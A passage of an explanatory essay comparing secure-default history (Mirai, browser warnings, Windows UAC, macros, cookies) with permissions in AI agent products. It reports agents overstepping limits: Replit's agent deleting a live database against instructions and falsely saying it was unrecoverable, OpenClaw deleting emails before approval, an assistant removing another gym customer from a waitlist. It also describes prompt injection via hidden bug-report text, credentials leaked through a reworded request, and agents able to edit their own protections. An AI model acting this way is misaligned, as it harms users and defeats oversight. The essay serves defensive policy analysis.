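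There are no comparable figures from before the laws, and a manufacturer that ships a shared password might not document it. Manufacturers may also have changed for other reasons, such as the publicity about Mirai or a move to accounts that owners set up through a phone app. Still, the camera is a good sign, since cameras were among Mirai's main targets.

Older devices remain a problem, as old database installations did. Censys found 117,000 login pages for one type of home router open to the internet and inferred that many owners had kept the factory settings. That may be right, but the login pages don't show whether the passwords had been changed.

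Attackers have also found other ways into devices. Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai, exploits flaws in their built-in software, and its offshoot Kimwolf uses a debugging service that some Android devices leave open. In March 2026 the US government took down servers that controlled both. Within four months, the number of known Aisuru servers was more than double what it had been before the operation, although Censys warns that this count comes from public reports of uneven quality. Antonakakis and colleagues predicted in 2017 that removing shared passwords would be only a first step. They also recommended a fail-safe default, in which devices block remote connections until someone allows them.

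Censys gives another example, similar to the position of an agent builder. In July 2026, more than 500,000 internet-connected machines were still running Boa, a small web server whose developers stopped working on it in 2005. Chip manufacturers include Boa in the SDKs they give to device makers, who build products on top, sometimes without knowing that Boa is there. The owner of a router built this way can't remove Boa and has to wait for an update, which may never come.

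A shop that builds on an agent SDK can at least change the settings it inherits, but its customers, like the router's owner, can't.

### Government guidance on agents

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, including CISA, published their guidance on agents on May 1, 2026. There is no penalty for ignoring it. A December 2025 guide led by CISA and ASD's ACSC had already recommended human oversight and fail-safes for AI in industrial control systems.

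ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate when uncertain. They also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. This second recommendation would rule out a refund agent that asks the clerk only when the model is uncertain. It is less clear whether an action classifier, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would satisfy it, because a designer chose to use the classifier but a model still decides which actions to block.

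The agencies also want human approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, and a person should review any request to delete logs. For everything else, they suggest classifying actions by likely harm and by how easily someone could reverse them. They don't set thresholds, so the shop would have to decide whether a $40 refund counts as high-impact.

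The guidance is much less demanding of vendors than CISA's alert on passwords. In the alert, CISA told manufacturers to remove default passwords and suggested three replacements. The guidance's section on secure defaults for agents has three short recommendations for both vendors and the organizations that deploy agents, and two of them are about keeping a system running when part of it fails. The section does not specify what an SDK should do with a builder's tool that has no permission setting.

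One of the agencies' scenarios shows the difference. To reduce friction, an organization gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments. In this account, the organization made the mistake. By the reasoning CISA applied to passwords in 2023, one should also ask why the product made broad access the easiest choice.

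GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real incident from August, in which an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal.

ASD's ACSC responded with a reminder about its guidance. But a default that tells agents to stop when uncertain might not have helped, because the agent may have been certain that removing the other customer would get its user a place. An approval prompt before any change to another person's booking would have been more reliable, provided the user read it and cared about the other customer. That customer, like the victims of Mirai's attacks, had no setting they could change to protect themselves.

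### A password is easier to test than a permission

An inspector can test a password rule by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. The result doesn't depend on who will use the cameras or what for. Banning shared default passwords also inconveniences buyers very little, because few of them, if any, need the same password as other buyers. Set-up takes perhaps a minute and only has to be done once.

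The right permission for a refund tool depends on how large the refunds are, whether the shop can recover a mistaken payment, who can write to the inbox, and how many prompts the clerk will read before starting to approve them without reading. A law requiring a person to approve every refund would impose real costs and probably lead clerks to approve many refunds carelessly.

An inspector could still test part of an agent SDK's behaviour by installing it, adding a dummy refund tool, setting no permissions and seeing whether the tool runs. She could also check whether the vendor's sample code turns approvals off, or whether one approval covers later calls. These tests have clear answers, but they cover only what happens before anyone changes a setting. If a developer's first change is to allow every tool call, an agent built on an SDK that passed all the tests could still pay refunds to fraudsters.

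A manufacturer can comply with the UK rule by making the owner choose a password, whatever password the owner then chooses. This suggests that regulators can act without deciding the right setting for every product. A law on agents could likewise require the forced choice discussed earlier, where an SDK won't start until the builder has said whether each tool needs approval.

California's approach might suit agents even better. A law could require reasonable default permissions and list a few defaults that always count as reasonable, such as refusing any tool that has no permission setting. Vendors could use one of these to be sure of complying, but could still choose other reasonable designs. Someone would have to keep the list current, because a default that looks cautious one year may be ordinary or useless two years later.

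The EU may face these questions first. A downloadable SDK that a company supplies commercially could fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, and hosted platforms are harder to classify. If the Act applies, somebody will have to decide before December 2027 what a secure default configuration means for an agent, and existing government guidance won't settle that question.

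The exception for custom products could matter too. If a contractor builds a custom refund agent for a shop, the two might be able to agree to leave out the approval step. The exception requires the manufacturer and the business customer to agree, but not the people whose orders and payments the agent handles.

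## What did browsers and Windows learn about warnings and blocking?

A vendor that can't choose one right permission for every refund tool can have its software ask a person each time, or it can set a default that decides without asking. Browser developers and Microsoft have tried both. People heeded rare warnings more often than security experts expected, but they approved frequent ones almost automatically. Blocking by default depended less on users' attention, but Microsoft and Google sometimes postponed or abandoned it when it disrupted things that people or businesses relied on.

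### How often people clicked through browser warnings

Browsers show a full-page warning when a site may install malicious software (malware) or may be imitating another site to steal passwords (phishing). They also show one, called an SSL warning, when they can't confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right site. The user can leave or click through to the page.

Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignored SSL warnings, but some participants in one study said they had clicked through because the laboratory felt safe or they wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured ordinary browsing, using data on 25.4 million warnings from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The data ran from late April to early July 2013. The table shows how often users clicked through.

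| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's SSL figure is the weakest because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions, while Chrome's comes from nearly 17 million warnings.

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. SSL warnings often weren't, because a badly configured website can trigger one without any attack. Chrome repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox by default saved an exception for that site's certificate. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who encounters two sites with SSL warnings, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. She clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although she makes the same visits in both. So part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates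 may be unrelated to how careful their users were.

Repetition probably also made people less attentive. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through it more often than they did for expired certificates (82% against 57%), and faster. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so an approval prompt for a refund should show the amount and the recipient without another click.

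Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise. Still, the Firefox result is a reason to doubt that developers who build agents will read prompts more carefully than other people.

### A redesign that changed behavior but not understanding

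Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a version with shorter, plainer text and a bright blue button for leaving the site. Users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing to the site.

The new text did little to improve understanding. In an online survey, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and gave two possible answers. 38% chose correctly with the old Chrome text and 49% with the new text, and the latter is about what guessing would produce.

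The researchers also randomly assigned different versions of the warning to some users of pre-release Chrome for a month in 2014. With the old warning, people left the site 31% of the time. The new text in the old layout raised that rate to only 32%, but the new text and layout together raised it to 58%. After Google gave the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

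So the layout persuaded many people to leave without helping them understand why. An agent vendor could similarly make "refuse" the prominent button on a refund prompt, but the clerk should approve most of the refunds she sees, while Google wanted nearly everyone to leave. If the safe-looking button is usually the wrong one, she will soon learn to click the other. She might also see 300 prompts in a day, while most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month.

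### What Windows Vista asked

Windows Vista, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, asked much more often. On earlier versions of Windows, most home users had administrator accounts, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) ran programs with limited rights, even for administrators. When a program needed more rights, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve.

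In 2008, Fathi, who was in charge of developing the core of Windows, reported Microsoft's own figures in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, people saw a prompt in half of their sessions (a session ended when they logged off, or after a day). Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why a prompt had appeared.

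A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because someone who has just chosen to install a program ought to approve the installation. The prompts were irritating for the same reason, and one user complained about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Computerworld called UAC one of Vista's most hated features, and The Register (2009) reported that the internet was full of advice on turning it off.

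UAC had a more lasting effect on software developers. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, as developers rewrote software that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third, partly because people make fewer changes to a computer after setting it up.

Approval prompts in agent SDKs might put similar pressure on tool developers. If one tool both looks up orders and pays refunds, the clerk has to approve even harmless lookups. The developer could eliminate most of those prompts by splitting it into a lookup tool and a refund tool, and requiring approval only for refunds.

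### What Windows 7 relaxed

Windows 7 kept UAC but asked less often. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists four levels, from always asking to never asking. The new default still asked when other companies' programs tried to change the system, but not when the user changed Windows settings.

Microsoft compared this default with Vista's in a test of two groups using an early version of Windows 7. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reported that people became irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session. About 1 in 7 sessions had that many under Vista's rule, compared with 1 in 24 under the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware infections, but DeVaan gave no sample size, and the test took place before attackers had much reason to study the new rule.

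To reduce the prompts, Microsoft let selected Windows programs gain administrator rights automatically. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), Russinovich acknowledged that malware could insert its own code into one of these programs and gain the same rights. He argued that this didn't make Windows 7 less secure than Vista, because malware could also trick people into approving a prompt. Early in Vista's development, Microsoft had wanted UAC's prompts to form a security boundary, a barrier that malware couldn't cross. It dropped that goal because of problems with usability and compatibility with existing programs, and then no longer prioritized fixing ways around UAC.

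Later history suggests that the change did more harm than he expected. According to Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, most ways of gaining administrator rights on Vista still showed the user a prompt. A public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC. Microsoft has fixed some, and some may not depend on the Windows 7 change. But malware regularly uses known techniques, some still work on Windows 11 without alerting the user, and few people switch to the level that always shows a prompt.

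Microsoft did give way on one point. In the test version of Windows 7, a script could turn UAC off without the user's consent. DeVaan replied that malware would already have to be running on the computer to do this, but commenters kept asking for a prompt just for changes to UAC itself. Within days, Microsoft agreed in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* to add one. An agent SDK needs the same protection, since an agent that can edit its own permissions can remove every other restriction.

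Microsoft has since designed a stricter replacement, called administrator protection. *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) said the feature would remove automatic approval, because malware could exploit it, and that Microsoft aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon". Microsoft disabled it in December 2025 because of a compatibility problem. When Microsoft began rolling it out again, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) listed it as off by default. Most people presumably still have the more permissive arrangement seventeen years after Windows 7.

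### Blocking macros in Office

A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals have used macros in Office files to spread malware since the 1990s. For years, Office showed a notification bar with a button that enabled the macros, and criminals only had to persuade people to click it.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. According to Thurrott, Microsoft explained that people were enabling malicious macros by clicking a button. Organizations could already turn on a similar block, but Sophos pointed out that Microsoft had taken at least 20 years to make blocking the default.

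The new default replaces the button, which users could click by reflex, with a banner. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the banner has only a "Learn More" link. The linked page describes the risk and, according to NCSC Ireland (2022), how to run the macros anyway by saving the file and removing a hidden label that marks it as coming from the internet.

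Microsoft started rolling out its block on Office macros on April 12. In July, a customer noticed that the block seemed to be gone and asked about it in the comments on Microsoft's blog post. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* reports that Microsoft confirmed the reversal in a reply. The company later said it had acted on user feedback and would restore the block after making it easier to use. Microsoft had restored the block by July 22, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022).

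Attackers had begun to change their methods before the reversal. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of two kinds of macro fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Monthly email campaigns using the more common kind fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Proofpoint counts reported by Computer Weekly.

The block can't have caused all of this directly, because it had reached only some customers by June. Some attackers probably moved early because Microsoft had announced its plans, and the number of campaigns may also vary for other reasons. Many attackers switched to file types that could get around the macro block. Information Security Buzz reports that their use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675% over the same months, and their use of disk-image files by more than 150%. These percentages come without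 starting numbers, and none of the figures measure whether fewer people became victims.

A fraudster might adapt in the same way. If the shop requires approval for refunds but lets its agent change delivery addresses without it, he can ask for a replacement kettle and have it sent to his own house.

### Chrome's new rule for cookies

In 2020, Google changed how Chrome handles cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, often to keep someone logged in. Chrome used to attach a site's cookies to every request it sent to that site, even when a different site had triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send an instruction to her bank, and the bank would treat it as coming from her.

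Websites could already prevent this by adding a SameSite label to their cookies, but many didn't. Google announced in May 2019 that Chrome would treat an unlabeled cookie as if it had a protective label. Chrome would still send the cookie when someone followed an ordinary link to the site, but not with most requests that other sites triggered. A site that needed the old behavior, for example for an embedded payment form, could label that cookie `SameSite=None` and send it over an encrypted connection.

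Google gave developers months of notice and showed warnings in Chrome's developer tools. In February 2020 it began applying the rule to a small share of users and gradually increased that share. On April 3 it reversed the change to avoid breaking websites for banking, groceries, government services or healthcare at the start of the pandemic. It resumed the rollout in July, and the rule has remained in place.

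The pause delayed the protection by about three months. It probably also made the rule easier to keep, because Google had acknowledged the risk of breaking things and sites had more time to add labels. Google also left a temporary exception for some login and payment systems, which let Chrome send an unlabeled cookie with certain requests from other sites for two minutes after the cookie was set.

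### Third-party cookies

Google gave up on a larger change involving third-party cookies. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site someone is visiting, usually an advertising company with code on the page. A company with code on thousands of sites can use its cookie to follow a person from one to the next.

Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019. In 2022, it started keeping a separate set of cookies for each site so that a tracker couldn't connect visits to different sites.

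Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed this to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. In January 2024 it restricted the cookies for 1% of Chrome users as a test. That July it proposed to let users choose instead, and in April 2025 it decided not to show them a new prompt for that choice. Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default, though people can block them in its settings.

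Google argued that blocking cookies before there was a replacement would push advertisers towards fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its characteristics and is harder for users to prevent. It also said publishers would lose money. In a Google experiment with 500 large publishers, advertising revenue fell by an average of 52% when cookies weren't available. Google cited disagreement among publishers, advertisers, developers and regulators when it abandoned its plan to block cookies.

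The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, blamed Google's advertising business. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, while Apple mainly sells devices. Competing advertising companies instead feared that Google would remove a tool they depended on while keeping its own data about people who use its search engine and YouTube. The UK's competition regulator took this seriously, and in 2022 Google made a binding commitment not to remove the cookies until the regulator's concerns were settled.

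So regulation limited what Google could do, and its advertising interests don't explain every delay. But Safari and Firefox had shown that a browser could block these cookies without waiting for advertisers to agree on a replacement. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, blocked them even though most of its income came from a search deal with Google. The critics are probably right that a company without an advertising business would have acted sooner, though it would also have faced less scrutiny from competition regulators.

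### Secure connections by default

Google's latest change concerns sites that use HTTP, which is unencrypted, instead of HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would by default ask for permission before opening a public HTTP site for the first time. Chrome already offered this as an option.

Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks the user only if that fails. According to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025), it warns people only about sites they haven't visited or rarely visit. PPC Land reports that Google initially excluded private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router.

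Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* describes an earlier step, planned for April 2026 with Chrome 147, for people who had already chosen stronger protection against dangerous sites. It isn't clear whether the October change then reached everyone else on schedule, and the history of third-party cookies is a good reason not to assume that an announced default has shipped.

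### Why some defaults lasted

The changes that lasted mostly broke things people could do without or repair. By 2020, 95–99% of page visits in Chrome already used HTTPS, so a warning about the rest would interrupt relatively few people. An agent vendor could similarly measure which tool calls builders almost never need and block those first. Blocking the refund tool would be much harder to sustain, because issuing refunds is the agent's job.

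Advance notice helped when website owners could fix the problem themselves, as they could by labeling cookies. It did little for efforts to block third-party cookies, where the companies that had to adapt also stood to lose money. More than four years of warnings gave those companies time to object as well as to prepare replacements.

Google and Microsoft could also release a change to a few users, watch for problems and reverse it. An agent SDK vendor has less control, because builders may stay on old versions or turn off telemetry. Usage data can lead vendors to favor convenience over safety. Microsoft could count UAC prompts within days, but the harm from removing some of them became clear only through attacks years later.

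The scope of the exceptions seems to have mattered too. Office lets people unblock one file and Chrome lets websites exempt one cookie, but the UAC setting that ended all the prompts also turned off the protection behind them, including a mode that limited what malware could do through Internet Explorer. People who were tired of one program's prompts couldn't exempt only that program. Russinovich explained that Windows had no list of exempt programs because developers would have added their own software to it during installation.

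He had a point, but without a list, annoyed users could only turn off all the prompts. An agent SDK could let the shop exempt refunds below $20 to the original card, but prevent the refund tool's installer from adding that exemption itself. A builder who can remove the most annoying prompts this way has less reason to turn on bypass mode.

A restrictive default is also easier to keep when people can't escape it by changing products. In one of the laboratory studies that Felt and colleagues cite, some participants had so much trouble getting past Firefox's SSL warning that they asked to use another browser. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop two outdated versions of web encryption in 2020. The pandemic delayed parts of the plan, but website owners who hadn't upgraded could no longer get around the change by telling visitors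 to use a different major browser.

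## Do agent systems repeat the open-database pattern?

Agent systems partly repeat the open-database pattern. People have put tens of thousands of agents and model servers on the public internet, often without a login, much as they did with databases a decade ago. But some of the best-known agent accidents involved no outsider. In those cases, the agent did the damage by mistake, using permissions it already had.

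### Model servers without a login

Ollama is a program that runs language models on the user's own computer, and an agent can use it instead of a vendor's hosted model. After installation, Ollama listens only on localhost, but its local interface doesn't require a login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). MongoDB 3.6 shipped with similar defaults.

People who run Ollama have a harder job securing it, because it has no built-in password to switch on. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the maintainers have repeatedly declined to add a login and have told users to put a proxy, a separate program that checks visitors, in front of it. Leaving out a login is reasonable for software meant for one laptop, but it works badly once people move the software to a rented server, as the developers of Redis and MongoDB found.

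LeakIX, which scans the internet continuously, counted 12,269 Ollama servers without a login in February 2026. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a Shodan search in April returned about 25,000 exposed servers, and in November the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open ones. The methods differ too much for these counts to show a trend. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a far larger number, 175,108, but this includes every server that appeared in 7.23 million observations, and many of those servers may have been online only briefly.

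Rapid7 also read the lists of models installed on the open servers. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 (54.8%) showed signs of outside access, such as model names that looked like a stranger's marker. A stranger can use the owner's hardware for free and can also create models with new standing instructions. If the refund shop ran its agent on an open server, someone might be able to tamper with the model that decides which refunds to request.

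The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 such servers, and 31% answered without requiring a login. The others may have had some protection or been offline.

### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendar and messaging apps, and that can run commands on the computer where it is installed. It became popular in the last week of January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the local machine by default. For remote use, the project's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel instead of a direct connection.

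Censys nevertheless saw the number of publicly reachable copies grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Most still required a token, a secret string that works like a password. If Censys has described the default correctly, people had opened these copies to the internet but usually kept the token requirement.

Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that another security company, SecurityScorecard, blamed "convenience-first defaults". That phrase may fairly describe what OpenClaw could do once installed, but it doesn't fit Censys's account of the network setting.

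The owner of an exposed copy may not have been the person who opened the port. Somebody has to set up a tunnel or open the copy to the network before it can be used on a rented server from a laptop. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that exposed copies were concentrated at large hosting providers, which suggested that people were reusing insecure set-ups. Some hosting companies may have supplied images with the port already open, like the machine images that removed protected mode from Redis. The scans can't establish who opened the port because they show only that a server is reachable.

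The table gives the main counts. The second comes from the news site Techzine, the fourth from *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), and the last from *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Reachable copies of OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 |
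| February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Techzine | 28,663 internet addresses |
| February 12 | SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
| March 31 | Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| July | Censys, reported by Sabin | More than 54,000 |

The figures in the third and fourth rows come from different companies, which weakens CyberDesserts's conclusion that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as owners responded to the publicity. Censys's figures nearly tripled between January and March and then fell slightly by July, although its searches may not have been identical each time. Some owners surely closed their servers, but new servers may have outnumbered the closed ones.

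Techzine also reports that attackers could take complete control of 12,812 of the 28,663 addresses. The cause seems to have been flaws in OpenClaw's code, which an update can fix without anyone changing a setting.

OpenClaw was much less cautious about what the agent could do. For *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers examined the code as it stood in February 2026. The main session, in which the owner talks to the agent, ran outside any sandbox by default and usually had all the rights of the owner's account. An owner who kept the defaults therefore had an agent that was closed to strangers but could run almost any command.

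The agent could also reach its own code and settings. In theory, malicious instructions in a web page could get it to turn off its protections. Microsoft had to fix the same problem in the test version of Windows 7.

OpenClaw's developers kept adding defences, including sandboxes for public sessions and lists of who may talk to the agent in a group chat. But Eykholt and colleagues found that permissions applied at four levels with complicated rules of priority, so users could easily weaken a protection without noticing. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including NemoClaw, Nvidia's attempt to put OpenClaw inside a safer runtime. They found that several protections failed in practice and that running the agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

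### Tool servers and gateways

MCP tool servers are closer to the old databases because the standard doesn't require a login. Anthropic published it in late 2024 without a login mechanism and added an optional one in March 2025.

Goldberg's early survey, *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. Goldberg's team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authentication. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* had found 12,520 by April 28, 2026, four days after its scanners started collecting the data. The total passed 21,000 in early May, but much of that rise may come from the scanners finding servers that were already online.

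Censys connected to each server and read its list of tools but did not run any of them. It classed 687 servers as offering control of the underlying system, and about 90 had tools whose names clearly indicated that they run commands. Nine handled payments, including one that listed a tool for creating them. Some of these servers are probably decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys suspected this of one server that appeared to contain a company's secret keys.

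A tool list isn't dangerous in itself, and some owners publish one deliberately. For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, Wiz went beyond listing tools and called some of them. About 70% of exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full tool list, about 42% returned real data, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. One server returned the balance of a named person's retirement account. Wiz didn't try the tools that write or delete, so it is unknown how many of those would have worked.

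Wiz blames old software, because nearly all the servers it found would still use the original version of the protocol. Censys, however, found 89% of servers on the March 2025 version. The companies may have looked at different servers, or many servers may have accepted whichever version the scanner proposed. The newer version still leaves login optional, so upgrading an open server doesn't by itself make it require a login.

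LiteLLM, a gateway through which organizations send requests to many companies' models, is the clearest repeat of the open-database pattern. A gateway can hold an organization's keys for all of those models. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) reports that 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways either accepted a default key or needed no login. If the owner hadn't set up a login, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator, and administrators could run their own code on the server.

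LiteLLM had a shared default administrator key, the same weakness that Mirai exploited in cameras. Its developers have since fixed this. Attackers were already exploiting a separate flaw to bypass the login for MCP tools, so some owners who had set a strong key were also at risk.

### Large totals that say little about logins

In September 2026 Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where AI software answers requests. According to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that a web server requires before it shows anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because a program that shows a page and then asks for a token, as most OpenClaw copies did, could be protected without such a gate.

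Censys counted 267,915 exposed servers running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) repeats Censys's warning that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable. The most common product was n8n, which automates tasks across other services and stores the passwords and keys for them. Of the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% had at least one critical flaw.

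The typical n8n server was about four months behind the latest release. If n8n's developers tightened a default, many owners wouldn't receive the change for about four months. Censys found that the oldest copies of four other products had hardly been updated in two and a half years. Some organizations may not know they have this software. Censys notes that developers with AI coding assistants can set it up in an afternoon, often with permissive settings.

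### Replit's database and an overfull inbox

None of these scans would have detected the problem that Jason Lemkin ran into in July 2025. Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him he couldn't restore the data, although he was able to.

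Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live apps. Without that separation, the agent could work directly on live data, and Lemkin doesn't seem to have loosened any settings to allow this. He had tried to tighten the agent's permissions in the only way available to him, by writing an instruction that the model could fail to follow.

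In a similar accident in February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive and told it to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. She wrote on X that her inbox was so large that OpenClaw had condensed its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait.

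Yue had chosen to connect the inbox, so a default wasn't the only cause. But the only approval step was a sentence in the conversation, and apparently no code checked the model's calls to the delete function before they ran. A sandbox around the computer wouldn't have helped much, since the emails were in an account that the agent had permission to use. OpenClaw would have needed a runtime rule that paused the agent before any deletion.

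### Two penetration tests

The IBM researchers also attacked two unnamed commercial agent products in 2025, with permission, to see what an intruder could do. Both products had been through stricter reviews than most open-source agents get, but they had many of the same weaknesses. Two products are a small sample, and both may have changed since.

The first product fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a developer labeled a bug report, the agent read it and proposed a fix. The researchers found that someone without permission to change the code could write a report containing instructions that the agent would follow but a person reading the page wouldn't see. The agent could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those could be used to start unapproved ones. From there the researchers reached the company's servers and copies of other customers' code.

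The development team had assumed that a developer who labelled a report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. Their case is strongest against approval like this, given once, before the agent has decided what to do. A clerk who is shown the prompt "refund $400 to this card" has a better chance of catching a harmful action, because she is judging the action itself rather than trying to spot a hidden instruction in an email.

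The second product was a platform where customers built their own agents. It placed few restrictions on the code those agents could run, because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The environment didn't limit outgoing connections and kept some data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see another's files. Here the weakness was in the shipped default, and customers couldn't have fixed all of it because the platform's owner controlled the environment.

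The existing monitoring didn't raise an alarm in the first test because the commands came from a trusted internal service. Wiz similarly says that a malicious call to an MCP server looks almost identical to a legitimate one. Such attacks can be harder to notice than a database ransom, where the attacker leaves a note.

### Where the comparison fails

The main reason to doubt that agent vendors can do what MongoDB did is that restrictions make an agent less useful. Closing a database to strangers inconveniences its owner very little. She may have to spend an hour changing addresses and passwords, but her own programs can still read and write the data. An agent, however, is useless if it can't act. Yue wanted OpenClaw to deal with her email, so each restriction takes away some of what she chose it for.

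Whether an action should be permitted also depends on the circumstances. A database can apply one rule to every outside connection, whatever its purpose. But a refund call is correct if the kettle arrived broken and loses money if the email is fraudulent, and the runtime receives the same text in both cases. Pirch and colleagues add that a skill, a set of written instructions that extends an agent, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the surrounding conversation. A builder who tests a skill therefore can't be sure which permissions it will use later.

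Leaving the judgement to the model doesn't fully solve this. One exposed agent that Wiz tested refused a plain request for secret credentials, but supplied them when the researchers described the same request as routine maintenance. Newer models may be harder to fool, but rewording a request can't get past a database's password requirement.

An agent can also receive hostile instructions without being reachable from the internet. The refund agent would still read whatever strangers send to the inbox even if every port on its computer were closed. OpenClaw also takes in outside content, including web pages, files and photos. CyberDesserts notes that when owners respond to a scan by closing the port, the agent's permissions stay the same.

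An agent can also do harm without an attacker, as when Lemkin and Yue lost data to their own agents' mistakes. The databases didn't act on their own, so keeping strangers out removed most of the danger.

### Settings that don't restrict the agent's work

These differences matter for refunds and deletions, but much less for many other settings. The shop gains nothing from letting strangers open its agent's control panel. A unique key for each copy of LiteLLM wouldn't stop anyone from sending a request to a model. A vendor can stop an agent from editing its own permissions, or keep one customer's files away from another's, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. For settings like these, the history of databases applies almost directly, and the usual complaint that secure defaults add friction is weak.

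Replit's separation of test and live data is nearly as convenient. The agent can still change and delete test data freely while someone is building an app, and a person needs to step in only when the changes go live. This is in effect a tiered default, and it would suit the refund shop too.

Even here, suddenly requiring a login would break existing programs that connect to Ollama without one. Ollama could avoid most of this disruption by using RavenDB's approach and requiring a login only when the owner makes Ollama reachable from other machines. People running a model on their own laptop would notice no change.

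Eykholt and colleagues want security researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, because few developers know enough to build one. An SDK vendor is well placed to include such a sandbox and turn it on by default. The sandbox would have contained much of the damage in both IBM tests, though Yue's agent would still have deleted her email.

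## Why did Claude Code stop asking first?

If an agent asks before it acts, a person has a chance to stop mistakes like the one that deleted Summer Yue's email. Claude Code used to ask before nearly every shell command and file change. During 2026 Anthropic replaced that default with auto mode, in which an action classifier decides instead of the user, mainly because it believed that many users had stopped reading the prompts. Its data are convincing evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a long series of prompts, but weaker evidence that the new default causes less harm in real work.

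### From option to default in five months

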